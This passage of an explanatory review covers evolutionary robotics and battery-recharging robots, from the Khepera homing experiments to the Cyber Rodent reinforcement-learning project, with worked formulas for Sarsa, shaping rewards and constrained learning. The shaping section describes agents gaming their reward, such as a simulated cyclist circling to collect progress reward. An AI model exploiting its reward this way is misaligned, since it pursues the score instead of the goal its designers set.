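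Seth's later essay *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis* gives a more general reason for caution. An observer decides which movements to group as one behaviour, and the mechanism inside the animal or robot need not match that grouping. Seth takes an example from the biologist Konrad Lorenz, who grouped several things that mother ducks do as parenting and later found that quite different stimuli triggered them. "Homing" is also an observer's label, and in Seth's experiment it covered two different mechanisms.

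The essay also uses Herbert Simon's example of an ant on a beach. The ant's path looks complicated to someone who cannot see the lumps of sand, but the ant may only be turning away from each lump it meets. Seth (2000), in *On the relations between behaviour, mechanism, and environment*, used models of foraging and choice to argue that surprisingly simple mechanisms can produce behaviour whose complexity researchers dispute. The Khepera's varied paths and well-timed returns are therefore weak evidence of a complicated mechanism, though this does not prove that its mechanism was simple.

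According to the essay, robots with noisy sensors in the homing experiment evolved to combine several senses, while robots with reliable sensors used only one. This summary is a little narrow, since the experiment also varied the robots' movements and the arena. Still, combining light, battery and wall readings describes the high-noise robots' behavior well, and it goes well beyond a single reflex.

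Fourteen years after the original experiment, Floreano and Keller still wrote that the robots had evolved a "neuronal representation of the environment" reminiscent of place cells. They added that the light sensors could locate the lamp but not measure its distance precisely. On their account, the representation let the robots use both their location and their battery level to time their return.

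The timing of the robot's returns is the best remaining argument that it had something like a map. A robot that always starts for home with 18 steps of charge left will arrive with 13 to spare if it starts five steps away, but only three if it starts 15 steps away. A robot that allowed for its distance could arrive with the same small reserve each time. Floreano and Mondada found that their Khepera regularly returned with about five steps of charge left.

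However, the recording given as evidence covers one life of 150 steps, long enough for only about three such returns. Each trip also began at the charger. The robot could cover about 130 cm in 45 steps at nearly full speed, or roughly three crossings of the arena, so a habit of making a few turns before steering towards the light could have produced the same regular timing.

Floreano and Mondada could have checked this by starting the robot at different distances from the charger with the same battery level, and recording when it turned back toward the charger. Their battery test used four starting places, but all were equally far from the charger.

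## What happened when the light, the charger or the arena changed?

An evolved robot can cope with a changed arena in two ways. It generalizes if its controller still works, with the same weights, in conditions that did not occur during evolution. If the controller fails, further evolution or learning may produce one that works, which is called re-adaptation. A robot that generalizes still reaches its charger right after someone rearranges the room, whereas re-adaptation by evolution takes many trials, and the battery may run flat in most of the early ones.

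Floreano and Mondada make a similar distinction between a single network and a population. A single network may respond to features that stay the same from one arena to another. A population also contains varied networks, some of which may suit the new arena better than they suited the old one.

### One controller in the wrong corner

Floreano tested the best homing controller from generation 240 in two altered arenas without changing its weights. In one test he disabled recharging and started the robot in the middle of the arena with an almost empty battery. It drove to the black corner as usual, then kept moving around on the black floor until the battery ran out.

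In the other test, Floreano moved the lamp to a neighbouring corner but not the charging area. The robot drove to the lamp and stayed near it until the battery ran out, making wider loops than it had on the black floor. Floreano thought it was probably looking for the black surface, as Seth's simulated robots seemed to do when Seth removed theirs. But the floor sensor gives a different reading over black paper, so the same network could produce wider loops elsewhere even if the robot wasn't searching.

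Both results fit a controller that approaches the light when the robot's charge is low. But moving the lamp was a hard test, because it was the only landmark in a nearly square arena. The robot's sensor readings were almost the same as if the whole arena had been turned by 90 degrees, so the robot had little information for detecting that the lamp was in the wrong place.

The robot could still have left the lit corner and tried another, but it didn't have enough energy. At top speed the Khepera covered about 3 cm per step, so the real charging area was roughly ten steps from the lamp. The robot normally reached the charging area with five or fewer steps of charge left. Returning at the last moment had scored well in an arena that never changed.

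### Eighty more generations

Floreano restarted the genetic algorithm from generation 240, once with the lamp in each of the other three corners, to see how quickly the population could recover. He left the charging area where it was and ran each case for 80 generations with the same score and settings.

Scores dropped at first, but not dramatically. With the lamp in either neighbouring corner, evolution took about 20 generations to produce a controller that scored as well as the best one in the original arena. Twenty generations is about 2,000 trials and would take roughly 21 hours at the original pace of 240 generations in about 250 hours. This is much faster than evolving from scratch, but too slow for a robot to adapt before its 20-second battery runs out.

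The best controllers recovered much faster when the lamp stood in the corner opposite the charger than when it stood in a neighbouring corner. With the lamp opposite the charger, a robot with a low battery has to drive directly away from the light instead of towards it, and Floreano argued that changing a few important weights could produce this reversal. If the lamp is in a neighbouring corner, the robot has to travel at an angle to the light, which requires changes to more weights.

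Floreano described these changes as reversing or rotating the robot's internal map. Floreano and Mondada's later overview described them as rotating the link between sensors and actions, which could happen with or without a map. The population's average score recovered no faster when the lamp was in the opposite corner than when it was in the other corners. Floreano took this as support for his explanation, because only controllers that already steered well by the light would gain from reversing their response to it.

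He then took one of the populations that had adapted to a neighbouring corner, put the lamp back over the charger and continued evolution for 30 generations. The best and average scores hardly fell, so the population had kept its ability to return to the charger in the original arena after 80 generations with the lamp elsewhere. It is unclear from these scores whether single controllers could manage both arenas or the population contained separate specialists for each.

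### Did leftover variety explain the recovery?

Floreano attributed the fast recovery to variety remaining in the population. The average score was still rising at generation 240, so the population had not yet converged on one design. Some controllers that were mediocre with the lamp over the charger outperformed the rest once the lamp had moved, and selection could start copying them immediately.

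He expected this ability to fade, because selection in a single arena gradually uses up the variety. As evidence, he noted that the average score did not improve over 30 generations after the return to the original arena. This evidence is weak, since the average had barely fallen and there was little to regain.

Floreano reported no direct measure of how much the strings of genes differed, and at least two other things could have helped:

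- **New mutations.** Each new string differed from its parents in about 20 of its 102 genes, so even a population of near-identical controllers would quickly have become varied again. Floreano and Mondada acknowledge that mutation maintains a spread of solutions around the best one.
- **Skills that still worked.** The controllers could already drive fast and turn at walls wherever the lamp was. They needed to change only how they found the charger.

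Restarting evolution from 100 copies of the best controller would have been a useful comparison. If the copies had also recovered within 20 generations, the variety left in the population would not have been necessary for recovery.

Floreano and Mondada also found that controllers re-adapted when they changed the robot, though they tested this in the corridor task, which involved no battery. They evolved controllers on the Khepera for 106 generations and then continued on the Koala, a larger six-wheeled robot, in a scaled-up corridor. The best scores recovered in about 30 generations. At one corner the Koala had to turn on the spot, whereas the Khepera could drive round without stopping.

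Even so, they doubted that this approach could keep producing new behaviour indefinitely. A population needs variety to cope with change, but too much variety makes it harder to keep a good solution.

### Obstacles caused more trouble

The method did much worse when Floreano and Mondada put small round obstacles, made of the same material as the walls, between the robot and the charger. When the obstacles were there from the first generation, the robot never learned to reach the charging area regularly.

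They then tried adding the obstacles only after the robot could find the charger. This experiment lasted almost 1,000 hours, about four times as long as the original run. The robots adapted to some extent, but even the best could reach the charger from only a very few starting positions.

One likely reason is that obstacles made chance visits to the charger rarer, so selection had fewer successful robots to act on. Getting around obstacles is also a more complicated skill than finding a moved lamp. The robot must interrupt its trip to the charger, drive round the object and then head for the light again, with little charge left.

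Floreano and Mondada wrote that the result raised a serious question about whether their method would work in harsher environments. They suggested encoding the network in the genes more efficiently and letting each robot learn during its life. In *Reducing Human Design and Increasing Adaptability in Evolutionary Robotics*, Floreano gives a practical case for such learning. A designer could evolve a controller in a typical arena and then let it tune itself to the place where it has to work. Evolution alone cannot respond to a change that comes and goes within one robot's lifetime.

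### Evolving the learning rules

One way to combine evolution and learning is to evolve the rules a network uses to change its weights, without encoding the weights in the genes. Floreano and Mondada first tried this in the looping corridor. Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolution and Learning in Autonomous Robotic Agents*, list the corridor as a limitation because nothing in it changed and evolution alone could have found equally efficient solutions.

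Urzelai and Floreano's *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses* (2001) reported tests under changed conditions. Their Khepera robot had to drive to a black area at one end of an arena to switch on a lamp at the other end, then drive to the lamp and stay under it. Its score was the share of 500 steps it spent under the lit lamp. The task resembles homing, but the robot had no battery to recharge.

The network had 12 units and 144 connections. Five bits for each unit specified whether its output excited or inhibited other units, which of four rules governed its incoming connections, and how fast those connections changed. Every connection began each trial at a random strength between 0 and 0.1 and could change every 100 milliseconds. The simplest of the four, called the Hebb rule after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active:

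change in w = η × (1 − w) × x × y

Here w is the strength of the connection, x the activity of the sending unit, y the activity of the receiving unit and η the learning rate. If w is 0.05, x is 0.8, y is 0.9 and η is 0.6, the first update adds 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.72, or about 0.41, and raises the strength to 0.46. If both units stay as active as they were, the next update raises it to 0.69. A connection can therefore go from very weak to fairly strong in a fifth of a second. The other three rules can also weaken a connection, for example when the receiving unit is active and the sending unit is not.

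None of these rules uses a reward. They respond only to activity inside the network, and evolution favours sets of rules that happen to produce high-scoring behaviour.

Urzelai and Floreano evolved ten populations with learning rules and ten with fixed weights, all in simulation. They then stopped evolution and tested the best controller from each population under new conditions.

| Change | Controllers with learning rules | Controllers with fixed weights |
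|---|---|---|
| Grey or black walls instead of white | Still did the task, usually with lower scores | None could do the task |
| Simulation to a real Khepera | Slight loss; some circled the lit area without stopping on it | Larger loss; robots got stuck on walls or could not approach the light |
| Khepera to Koala | Slight loss | Larger loss; robots drove in loops and crossed the lit area by chance |
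| Switch and lit area in new positions, in simulation | Scores fell by about 25% | Scores fell by about 65% |

This success depended on the connections changing. When Urzelai and Floreano set one successful robot's connections to random, maximum or average strengths and froze them, the robot scored zero in every case. They also evolved controllers whose connection strengths varied at random, and these did poorly in both old and new conditions.

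Urzelai and Floreano avoided saying that the robots learned, because they had no evidence that the robots gained new knowledge or skills. For example, the robot was attracted to a black stripe that marked the switch, but this attraction disappeared once the lamp was on. The robot had acquired a way to reset its connections quickly as its situation changed.

These rules probably would not have got the homing robot out of the wrong corner. In the rearranged arenas, the area where the robot scored points was still under the lamp, but Floreano had separated the homing robot's lamp from its charger, so following the light was the mistake. A robot would need to detect that it had failed to recharge and change its behaviour in response. A battery sensor could detect the failure, but Urzelai and Floreano did not test their rules on recharging.

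### Building a recharging controller in stages

In *Incremental Robot Shaping*, Urzelai, Floreano and colleagues returned to recharging with a controller made of separate modules. They put a Khepera robot in a 40 by 60 cm arena with a metal charging bar on one wall and a light bulb above it. As in the 1996 experiment, a cable supplied the power and the battery was simulated, but recharging now took five seconds rather than happening instantly.

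The controller had four modules:

- **Wander** drove straight ahead.
- **Obstacle avoidance** learned by trial and error, with a reward when the infrared readings fell and a punishment when they rose.
- **Light following** steered towards the bulb.
- **Recharge** kept the robot still until the battery was full.

At each step, every module calculated an activation level from the sensor readings and the activity of the other modules, and the module with the highest level controlled the robot. The designers had programmed all the movements except obstacle avoidance. Evolution set the weights that determined when each module took control.

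The score rewarded straight driving and distance from walls, and again had no term for the charger. A robot that never recharged could score at most about 0.5. After 25 generations the best controllers scored above 0.7 and coordinated all four modules properly. The 40 generations took about two days on the physical robot, compared with ten days for the original experiment. Urzelai and colleagues estimated that the built-in knowledge made adaptation almost ten times faster.

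These modules already contained much of what the 1996 robot had to discover, including light following and waiting at the charger. Evolution only had to find when each was useful. This is a good way to build a working robot, but it is a weaker test of whether recharging can appear without a designer specifying it.

In a second stage, Urzelai and colleagues added a gripper, small objects and two new modules for picking objects up and dropping them outside the arena. They kept the already evolved genes fixed and ran another 40 generations with extra points for handling objects. The best controllers combined object handling with recharging after about 15 generations. In a test, the best robot removed five of eight real objects. When its battery was nearly empty, it headed for the light with an object still in its gripper, steered round another object on the way, and recharged.

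Urzelai and colleagues then replaced the 10 mm wide objects with 25 mm wide ones, a change that did not affect recharging. At first the robot sometimes confused the larger objects with walls, but it recovered without further evolution. In an earlier version of the experiment, Floreano and Urzelai plotted the same kind of recovery over 200 attempts of about three seconds each, or ten minutes in total.

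The robot could correct its guesses because it could check them. It lowered its gripper in front of whatever it had found, and a light beam between the jaws detected whether there was an object to pick up. The result served as the reward for that module. No module learned the charger's location in a similar way. The light-following module always drove towards the light, so a misplaced lamp would probably have misled this robot too.

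### Choosing among ready-made behaviours

*Approches évolutionnaires pour la robotique modulaire et anticipatoire* (Godzik, 2005), a doctoral thesis from Université Paris-Sud, took the idea of ready-made parts further. Its evolved controllers, called "supervisors", choose a behaviour from a library at each step, such as exploring or going towards the light, instead of setting the wheel speeds. A designer can write these behaviours by hand or evolve them beforehand, and a supervisor can also choose among other supervisors.

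Godzik tested supervisors on exploration with battery recharging and compared them with networks that controlled the wheels directly. He thought the choice of behaviours and robustness in new conditions might be weak points, so he also gave the supervisors larger libraries of behaviours and tested them in conditions they had not evolved in. A supervisor can only use the behaviours in its library, so if its only way of finding the charger is to approach the light, choosing well will not help when the lamp is in the wrong place.

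Godzik ran all of his evolution in simulation and transferred few of the results to physical robots. One of these was a rubbish-collecting Khepera with a limited energy supply, for which he found the supervisor approach indispensable. His physical robots drew power through a cable, so he did not have to recharge real batteries.

Godzik also studied networks that change during a robot's life. In one existing design, called auto-teaching, evolution produces both the controller and a second network that teaches it. He found clear defects in how these robots generalized. He proposed an alternative in which the controller also predicts its next sensor readings and uses the errors to adjust its weights. This design generalized more robustly and showed a slight ability to adapt, but it still had weaknesses over long periods.

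If a robot predicts that its battery reading will rise at the lamp and the reading doesn't rise, the prediction error is evidence that something has changed. The robot still needs a way to respond by searching for the charger.

### Robots that adjust while they run

Methods that let a robot adjust its own behaviour in use are still in their infancy, according to *Online Adaptation of Autonomous Robots*, Baldini's (2026) doctoral thesis from the University of Bologna. The thesis is about adaptation in general, not recharging. Baldini used robots with very little computing power so that a sophisticated controller would not hide what makes adaptation possible. His experiments covered faults in the robot, changes in the environment, and robots that had to adapt to one another.

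He found that the robot must be able to evaluate its own performance and must re-evaluate behaviours it has already tested. The amount and timing of the changes matter too. The score in the 1996 experiment would meet the first requirement, since the Khepera could calculate it from its own wheels and sensors. Re-evaluation would matter after someone moved the lamp, because a controller's old high score would no longer indicate how well it could find the charger.

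Baldini also describes a problem he calls "situationality", in which outside circumstances determine how well a robot performs, whatever its abilities. For example, a poor controller that happens to start beside the charger may outlast a good one that starts behind an obstacle. If the robot compares the two after one trial each, it may keep the worse one.

Longer or repeated trials would make the comparison fairer, but they use more energy. The 1996 Khepera could keep testing controllers after its simulated battery ran out, but a robot running on its own battery can try only as many new behaviours as its charge allows. It also has to keep enough energy to reach a charger, which it may not have found yet.

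## What did the Cyber Rodent robots learn within their own lifetimes?

The Cyber Rodents were rat-like robots that ran without a cable and recharged from real battery packs lying on the floor. The neuroscientist Kenji Doya led the project in Japan in the 2000s, and Eiji Uchibe developed much of the software. A Cyber Rodent could change its controller while it ran, according to the rewards it received, whereas the 1996 Khepera drove with fixed weights.

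### Why build a robot that has to eat?

In an early account of the project, Doya says that emotions support survival and reproduction. Hunger, thirst and pain help keep an individual alive, while love and sexual desire help it have offspring and protect them. He argues that a robot would need something like emotion only if it could learn and its performance affected whether people kept it switched on and kept building robots like it.

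The Cyber Rodent project aimed to find the origins of "our reward and affective systems", according to *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (Elfwing, 2007), a doctoral thesis written within the project. Animals have no designer to choose their rewards, so evolution must have shaped what they find rewarding. The project later let evolution shape some of the robots' rewards too, but the robots first had to be able to learn from a reward that people had written.

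Doya did not expect the robots to be useful for housework or nursing in the near future. He thought some hobbyists might enjoy watching them as a kind of "high-tech bonsai art".

### The robot and its food

A Cyber Rodent was 22 cm long and weighed 1.75 kg, 25 times as much as a Khepera. It drove on two wheels at up to 1.3 metres per second. Its sensors included a wide-angle camera, an infrared range sensor, seven infrared proximity sensors, gyros and accelerometers. One chip picked out patches of colour in the camera image and another ran the controller, so the robot could learn without a workstation.

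An infrared port let two robots copy programs or data to each other. The researchers called this mating because the data could include the "genes" for a new controller. By 2007 the project had four of these robots.

The battery packs carried red, green or blue lights, and the robot latched onto the packs with a magnetic jaw. Elfwing contrasts this with powering a Khepera through a cable and letting robots draw current from an electrified floor, two common ways of avoiding the battery problem. Elfwing saw the need to find energy as one of the things the robots shared with animals.

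A pack could lie anywhere, so remembering one location was of little use and the robot had to look for a pack each time. The magnet made contact easier because the robot did not have to line itself up with a fixed dock. However, people had to supply the packs.

The group later built two-wheeled smartphone robots that recharge at wireless charging bases and copy their genes by displaying QR codes, according to the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology's *Adaptive Systems Group* web page.

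### Learning to capture a pack

Doya describes a robot that starts by sending random commands to its wheels. It receives a reward when it catches a battery pack and recharges. By associating the reward with what it sensed and did beforehand, it gradually learns to drive straight to the nearest pack.

Sarsa, one of the two learning methods that Elfwing used, shows how this can happen. The robot keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s. Suppose the state is the direction and distance of the nearest pack, and an action is a pair of wheel speeds. The robot repeats these steps:

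1. It observes the state s and chooses an action a, usually one with a high estimate.
2. It moves and receives a reward r, which is 1 if the jaw has caught a pack and 0 otherwise.
3. It observes the new state s′ and chooses its next action a′.
4. It corrects its estimate for the action it has just taken.

The correction is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward worth less the longer the robot has to wait for it. The name Sarsa comes from the sequence in the formula: state, action, reward, state, action.

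Suppose a pack lies half a metre ahead and the estimate for driving forward is 0.40. The robot drives forward and catches nothing, but it is now closer to the pack. It decides to drive forward again, an action with an estimate of 0.60. If α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the first estimate becomes

0.40 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.60 − 0.40) = 0.414

The robot has received no reward yet, but the estimate has risen because the move led to a more promising situation. If the robot had then decided to turn away, an action with an estimate of 0.20, the first estimate would have fallen to 0.378. Q-learning, the other method Elfwing used, always updates the estimate as if the robot will take the best available action next, so it would have raised the estimate to 0.414 in both cases.

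This process starts slowly. If every estimate starts at zero, the first capture raises the estimate for the final action to 0.1 and changes nothing else. On the next identical trip, the estimate for the action before it rises by only 0.009 (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1). Elfwing therefore used a version of Sarsa that also passes part of each correction back to earlier actions. If the share shrinks to 81% with each step back, the first capture immediately raises the estimate for the second-to-last action by 0.081 and the one before it by 0.066.

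The robot also cannot try every action at every distance and angle. Elfwing covered the range of states with several overlapping grids and stored part of the estimate in each grid square. Similar states share some squares, so what the robot learns about a battery pack at 50 cm also changes its estimate for one at 48 cm.

In an early simulation of two robots learning to mate, Elfwing used Q-learning and concluded that the robots needed actions lasting several steps, which made each robot more predictable to its partner. He later found that ordinary actions worked well enough after he switched to Sarsa and, more importantly, to the finer grids. He calls his earlier conclusion premature and takes it as evidence that people are bad at choosing such settings by hand.

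### What the designers supplied

The robot in Doya's account learned how to approach a battery pack, but the designers programmed it to treat catching one as a reward. They also put bright lights on the packs and gave the robot hardware that detected patches of colour.

MIT Technology Review's short article *I, Rodent* (2004) reports a somewhat different reward, which a robot received when it approached a battery pack or turned to face a mate. This gives the robot much more guidance than a reward on capture, because it can learn from a partly successful attempt. The accounts may describe different experiments, since the project also used supplementary rewards to speed up learning. *Evolution of rewards and learning mechanisms in Cyber Rodents* (2011) explains that a robot exploring blindly takes a long time to learn if only isolated goals bring a reward.

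Rewarding each capture also doesn't teach a robot when to recharge. Unless the state includes the battery level, the robot learns to value a pack equally whether its own battery is full or nearly empty. Of the five things a robot must do to stay charged, this kind of learning mainly covers finding the charger and making contact. In other experiments in the project, an evolved neural network used the battery level to choose between looking for packs and looking for mates.

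The learned behaviour should generalize to packs in new places, because Doya positioned them randomly and the robot steered by what it saw. It would still depend on the lights, so a robot that had learned to approach lit packs would presumably also approach a lit pack with no charge.

Unlike the Khepera with the misplaced lamp, a Cyber Rodent that grabbed an empty battery pack could learn from the mistake. Suppose the robot expects a reward of 0.9 from grabbing a pack, and the learning rate α is 0.1. Each empty pack reduces the estimate by a tenth of its current value, so after seven of them it has fallen by more than half. But the robot does not learn from this where the working packs are, and if they look the same as the empty ones, it will become less attracted to them too.

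### How fast to learn and how much to explore

Doya's group wanted robots to adapt their own learning settings, reward, learning algorithm, and way of representing their situation. Experts usually make these choices by trial and error, according to OIST's *Adaptive Systems Group*.

Eriksson, Capi and Doya (2003), in *Evolution of meta-parameters in reinforcement learning algorithm*, started with the learning rate and the amount of exploration. A high learning rate lets a robot respond quickly to change, but also makes it overreact to a lucky or unlucky attempt. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls exploration. The robot chooses action a with a probability proportional to

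e^(Q(s, a)/τ)

If two actions have estimates of 0.6 and 0.4, the robot chooses the better one 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, but only 55% of the time at a temperature of 1.

Eriksson and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find both settings in simulated foraging tasks. Elfwing adds that the number of battery packs changed as the robots learned, so a setting that worked well when packs were plentiful could work badly later.

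In an experiment of this kind described by Doya, each simulated robot first had time to learn, and the program then counted how many packs it captured. The robots that captured the most passed on their learning settings, with some mixing and random changes. They did not pass on what they had learned, so each new robot had to learn to approach packs from the beginning. Selection favoured good learners, but the score counted recharging directly, unlike the 1996 score.

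The best learning rate and the best temperature depended strongly on each other, so a designer could not tune them one at a time. One likely reason is that a robot explores more at a higher temperature, so its results vary more and it needs smaller corrections to average them out. Eriksson and colleagues then tried the evolved settings on physical Cyber Rodents and found that they helped those robots learn too.

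Elfwing ran most of his experiments in a Matlab simulation of the robots. When he transferred evolved learning settings and supplementary rewards to two physical robots, they learned to forage and mate about as well as the simulated ones. The transfer is easier for a robot that learns than it was for Seth's evolved controllers, because the robot can keep correcting its estimates in the real world.

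### Several controllers in one robot

A robot learns faster with a simple representation of its surroundings than with a detailed one. Uchibe and Doya, in *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Heterogeneous Modules* (2005), gave one physical Cyber Rodent three controllers, or modules, and let it choose among them.

The robot had to reach a fixed destination in the centre of a 3 by 3 metre field with six obstacles, two of them tall enough to hide the destination. It received a reward of 1 for arriving and −0.1 for hitting something. Each attempt lasted at most a minute. Finding a battery pack behind an obstacle poses much the same problem, although this task involved no pack.

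| Module | What it used | Time per decision | Performance on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate | The direction of the destination | 0.25 seconds | Drove straight at the destination and hit low obstacles; never improved, because its designers had fixed it |
| View-based | The current view of the destination and the nearest obstacle | 0.5 seconds | Matched the innate module after about 300 attempts but never beat it |
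| Place-based | The robot's estimated position and heading | 1.2 seconds | Learned much more slowly but ended up better than the view-based module |

The robot was more likely to choose a module that predicted a high reward from the current situation. When one module controlled the robot, the others also learned from that attempt. The program gave the attempt more weight if the learning module would have been more likely to take the same actions. For example, if the controlling module chose an action with a probability of 0.4 and the learning module would have chosen it with a probability of 0.2, that action halved the weight.

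With all three modules, the robot matched the innate module after about 150 attempts, or at most two and a half hours of driving. After 500 attempts, it was better than any module alone. It often used the view-based module in the middle of training, which gave the place-based module useful experience that would have taken much longer to collect by itself.

Uchibe and Doya also tested a version that accounted for how long each module took to decide. At the end of training, this version still used the view-based module where the path was clear, because it let the robot react sooner and drive a little faster. They concluded that it is not always best for a robot to stop using simple representations as it progresses to complex ones.

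The designers gave the place-based module a map, and the Cyber Rodent learned how to drive from each position the module estimated. The module made these estimates by combining the directions of four landmarks with a model of the robot's movements. In principle, such a module can keep estimating the robot's position for a while after the landmarks disappear, an ability that Floreano and Mondada never demonstrated in their Khepera.

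*Cooperative and Competitive Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2018), which introduced a replacement, describes the earlier method as unstable and says its use in robot control was quite limited, partly because it assumed a fixed set of separate actions.

In simulation, Elfwing tried another way of dividing up a task. His robot had to capture a pack and take it back to a nest, and it learned the parts of this task while an evolutionary program arranged them into a hierarchy. Learned skills passed directly to the next generation, which does not happen in biological evolution. The best hierarchy depended heavily on the surroundings, so one that evolved in one arena might work poorly in another.

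### Putting survival ahead of other rewards

A Cyber Rodent had to catch battery packs, avoid collisions and find mates. If a designer just adds up the rewards for these tasks, the robot may neglect one of them.

Suppose a robot also receives a small reward for exploring. It gets 1.0 points a minute if it only wanders and catches no battery packs, and 0.9 if it forages, with 0.6 from exploring and 0.3 from packs. A robot that maximizes its total reward will therefore wander until its battery runs out.

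Uchibe and Doya, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards* (2009), treat some rewards as requirements instead. The robot maximizes the average of one reward while keeping the average of each of the others at or above a threshold:

maximize average r₁, with average rᵢ ≥ Gᵢ for every other reward i

If the wandering robot had to earn at least 0.2 points a minute from battery packs, it would have to forage instead.

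This method adjusts the controller directly, without deriving it from a table of estimates. After each attempt, the program estimates how a small change in each controller parameter would affect each average reward. If the robot meets every requirement with room to spare, the program makes the change that most increases r₁. If the robot only just meets a requirement or fails it, the program removes the part of the change that would affect that requirement and adds a correction towards meeting it.

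Uchibe and Doya tested the method in two simulations, neither of which involved a battery. One was a small decision problem with three states, one reward to maximize and three to keep at or above zero. Over 20 runs, their method met the requirements early and found the best acceptable policy. A program that maximized the sum of the rewards earned more of the main reward but broke one of the requirements. Another program fixed any broken requirement before pursuing the main reward. It met the requirements more slowly and failed to maximize the main reward.

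In the other simulation, a robotic arm earned its main reward by moving close to any of four objects. One object brought a penalty and another a bonus. With a threshold of zero, the arm learned to avoid the penalized object after about 1,000 attempts. When Uchibe and Doya raised the threshold to 0.5, it gradually stopped touching anything except the object with the bonus. The arm's behavior therefore depended strongly on thresholds that the experimenters had chosen.

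Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, used the same approach on three physical Cyber Rodents. The robots shared a walled 6 by 5 metre field with many battery packs and four obstacles. The rewards for collisions, recharging and mating were fixed and served as constraints. Within these constraints, the robots learned to maximize another reward, which was based on their own sensor readings and evolved as they ran.

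After about 130 minutes, all three robots were foraging well enough to keep running in that field. Without the requirements, a robot that maximized its sensor-based reward only wandered around. Uchibe and Doya acknowledge that the method was slow and the robots took longer to learn to avoid obstacles than in the group's earlier experiments.

A robot that takes over two hours to learn to recharge itself needs enough energy to last until then, from a source such as a large battery, packs it meets by chance or a helper. The requirement also applies to the average reward rather than the charge, so a robot can meet it and still run flat. A robot that catches ten packs in ten minutes and none in the next forty has the same average as one that catches a pack every five minutes, but it is much more likely to run out of energy.

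### Four robots running for hours

The project's most direct demonstration of self-sufficiency was a colony of four physical Cyber Rodents that Doya and Uchibe described in 2005. Elfwing reports that the colony sustained itself for "hours of operation". The robots learned three basic behaviours by reinforcement learning. Evolution had already optimized supplementary rewards for all three, so the robots did not have to discover everything during the demonstration.

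Elfwing does not name the behaviours, but they were probably foraging, mating and avoiding collisions, the three things Uchibe and Doya rewarded in their later hardware experiment. The designers had again chosen the main goals and supplied the battery packs.

"Hours" is a vague measure of self-sufficiency. Running for three hours would be impressive if a full battery lasted 40 minutes, as the Khepera's did, but would show little if it lasted four hours. A stronger test would measure how long each robot ran on one charge, how many packs it caught and how often a person had to step in. It would also compare the colony with robots running hand-written foraging programs, to find out how much the learning contributed.

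A reporter from MIT Technology Review saw Cyber Rodents in Okinawa in 2004. Two circled each other in a mating dance and others foraged for battery packs, while one sat still. Doya called it lazy because it did not spend energy to get a reward, and the reporter thought it probably would not last long. He expected that the robots would compete for power and might even form territories and alliances. Doya and Taniguchi (2019) recount in *Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence* that some simulated colonies later split between robots that mated only when fully charged and others that mated even when their batteries were low.

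## Can evolution supply the rewards that keep a learning robot alive?

Extra rewards for partial progress can eliminate much of a Cyber Rodent's blind search for its first battery pack, but the robot may learn to collect these rewards instead of packs. Stefan Elfwing and his colleagues on the Cyber Rodent project used evolution to design the extra rewards. Yuji Kanagawa and Kenji Doya later used evolution to set the entire reward, though only for simulated agents.

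### Extra rewards and how they mislead

Animal trainers often reward an animal for each step towards a difficult behaviour, a technique the psychologist B. F. Skinner named shaping. Elfwing mentions pigs that learned to vacuum a floor this way. In reinforcement learning, a shaping reward is an extra reward that guides the learner towards situations where it can earn the main reward.

Elfwing also describes a simulated cyclist that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 to ride to a target. They rewarded it for moving towards the target but did not penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in tiny circles near the start.

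A robot looking for a battery pack could exploit the same kind of reward. Suppose it receives 1 for catching a pack and 0.1 for every step towards one. If it repeatedly drives one step towards a pack and one step back, it earns as much in 20 steps as it would for catching the pack, and it can keep doing this until its battery runs out.

A potential-based shaping reward removes this loophole. Each state s has a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher in more promising states. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

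F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is again the discount rate. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the potential is 0.5 at 50 cm from a pack and 0.6 at 40 cm. Moving closer earns 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04, and moving back earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.15. With the second step discounted, the round trip is worth 0.04 − 0.135 = −0.095. A robot that stands still for two steps gets exactly the same total, so it gains nothing by going back and forth.

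Over a longer drive, the potentials of all the states in between cancel out. After n steps, the discounted total is

γⁿ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

As n grows, the first term approaches zero, leaving −Φ(first state) regardless of how the robot drove. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that, under standard assumptions, adding a reward of this form does not change which behaviour is best.

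This guarantee is less useful for a robot with a limited battery. If the potential is highest in an empty corner, the robot can eventually learn to ignore the corner, but it may run out of power first. The proof also doesn't show how to choose the potential. The ideal choice would be the total reward the robot can expect from each state, since every step would then give it accurate feedback, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the problem.

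Elfwing cites Wiewiora's later result that a potential-based reward has the same effect as starting the robot's estimates at the potential function Φ instead of at zero. A robot that inherits a potential function therefore inherits a first guess about how promising each situation is, while its main goal stays the same.

### Evolution with only a few robots

Most evolutionary experiments use a central program that compares all the candidates and chooses the parents. In embodied evolution, a group of robots exchange genes among themselves without a central program choosing the parents.

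Watson, Ficici and Pollack introduced the method in 2002 with eight small robots that evolved to drive towards a light. Each robot's controller had only four weights. The robots broadcast their genes to any robot nearby, and the more successful ones broadcast more often and were less likely to accept genes from others. All eight robots drew their power from an electrified floor.

Elfwing wanted robots that had to work for both energy and offspring, but the project's four Cyber Rodents were far too few for a population, so he hosted a subpopulation of "virtual agents" in each robot. Each agent had its own genes and controlled the robot for a limited time before the next one took over.

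This makes a large population possible but takes much longer, because only one agent per robot can drive at a time. *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies* (Elfwing and Doya, 2014), a later study, simulated a population of 80 that drove in groups of four, with each individual living for 288 seconds. On four physical robots, one generation would take 96 minutes and the study's 1,000 generations 67 days of non-stop driving. Elfwing and Doya considered even hundreds of generations infeasible in hardware.

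### The 2005 version counted battery packs

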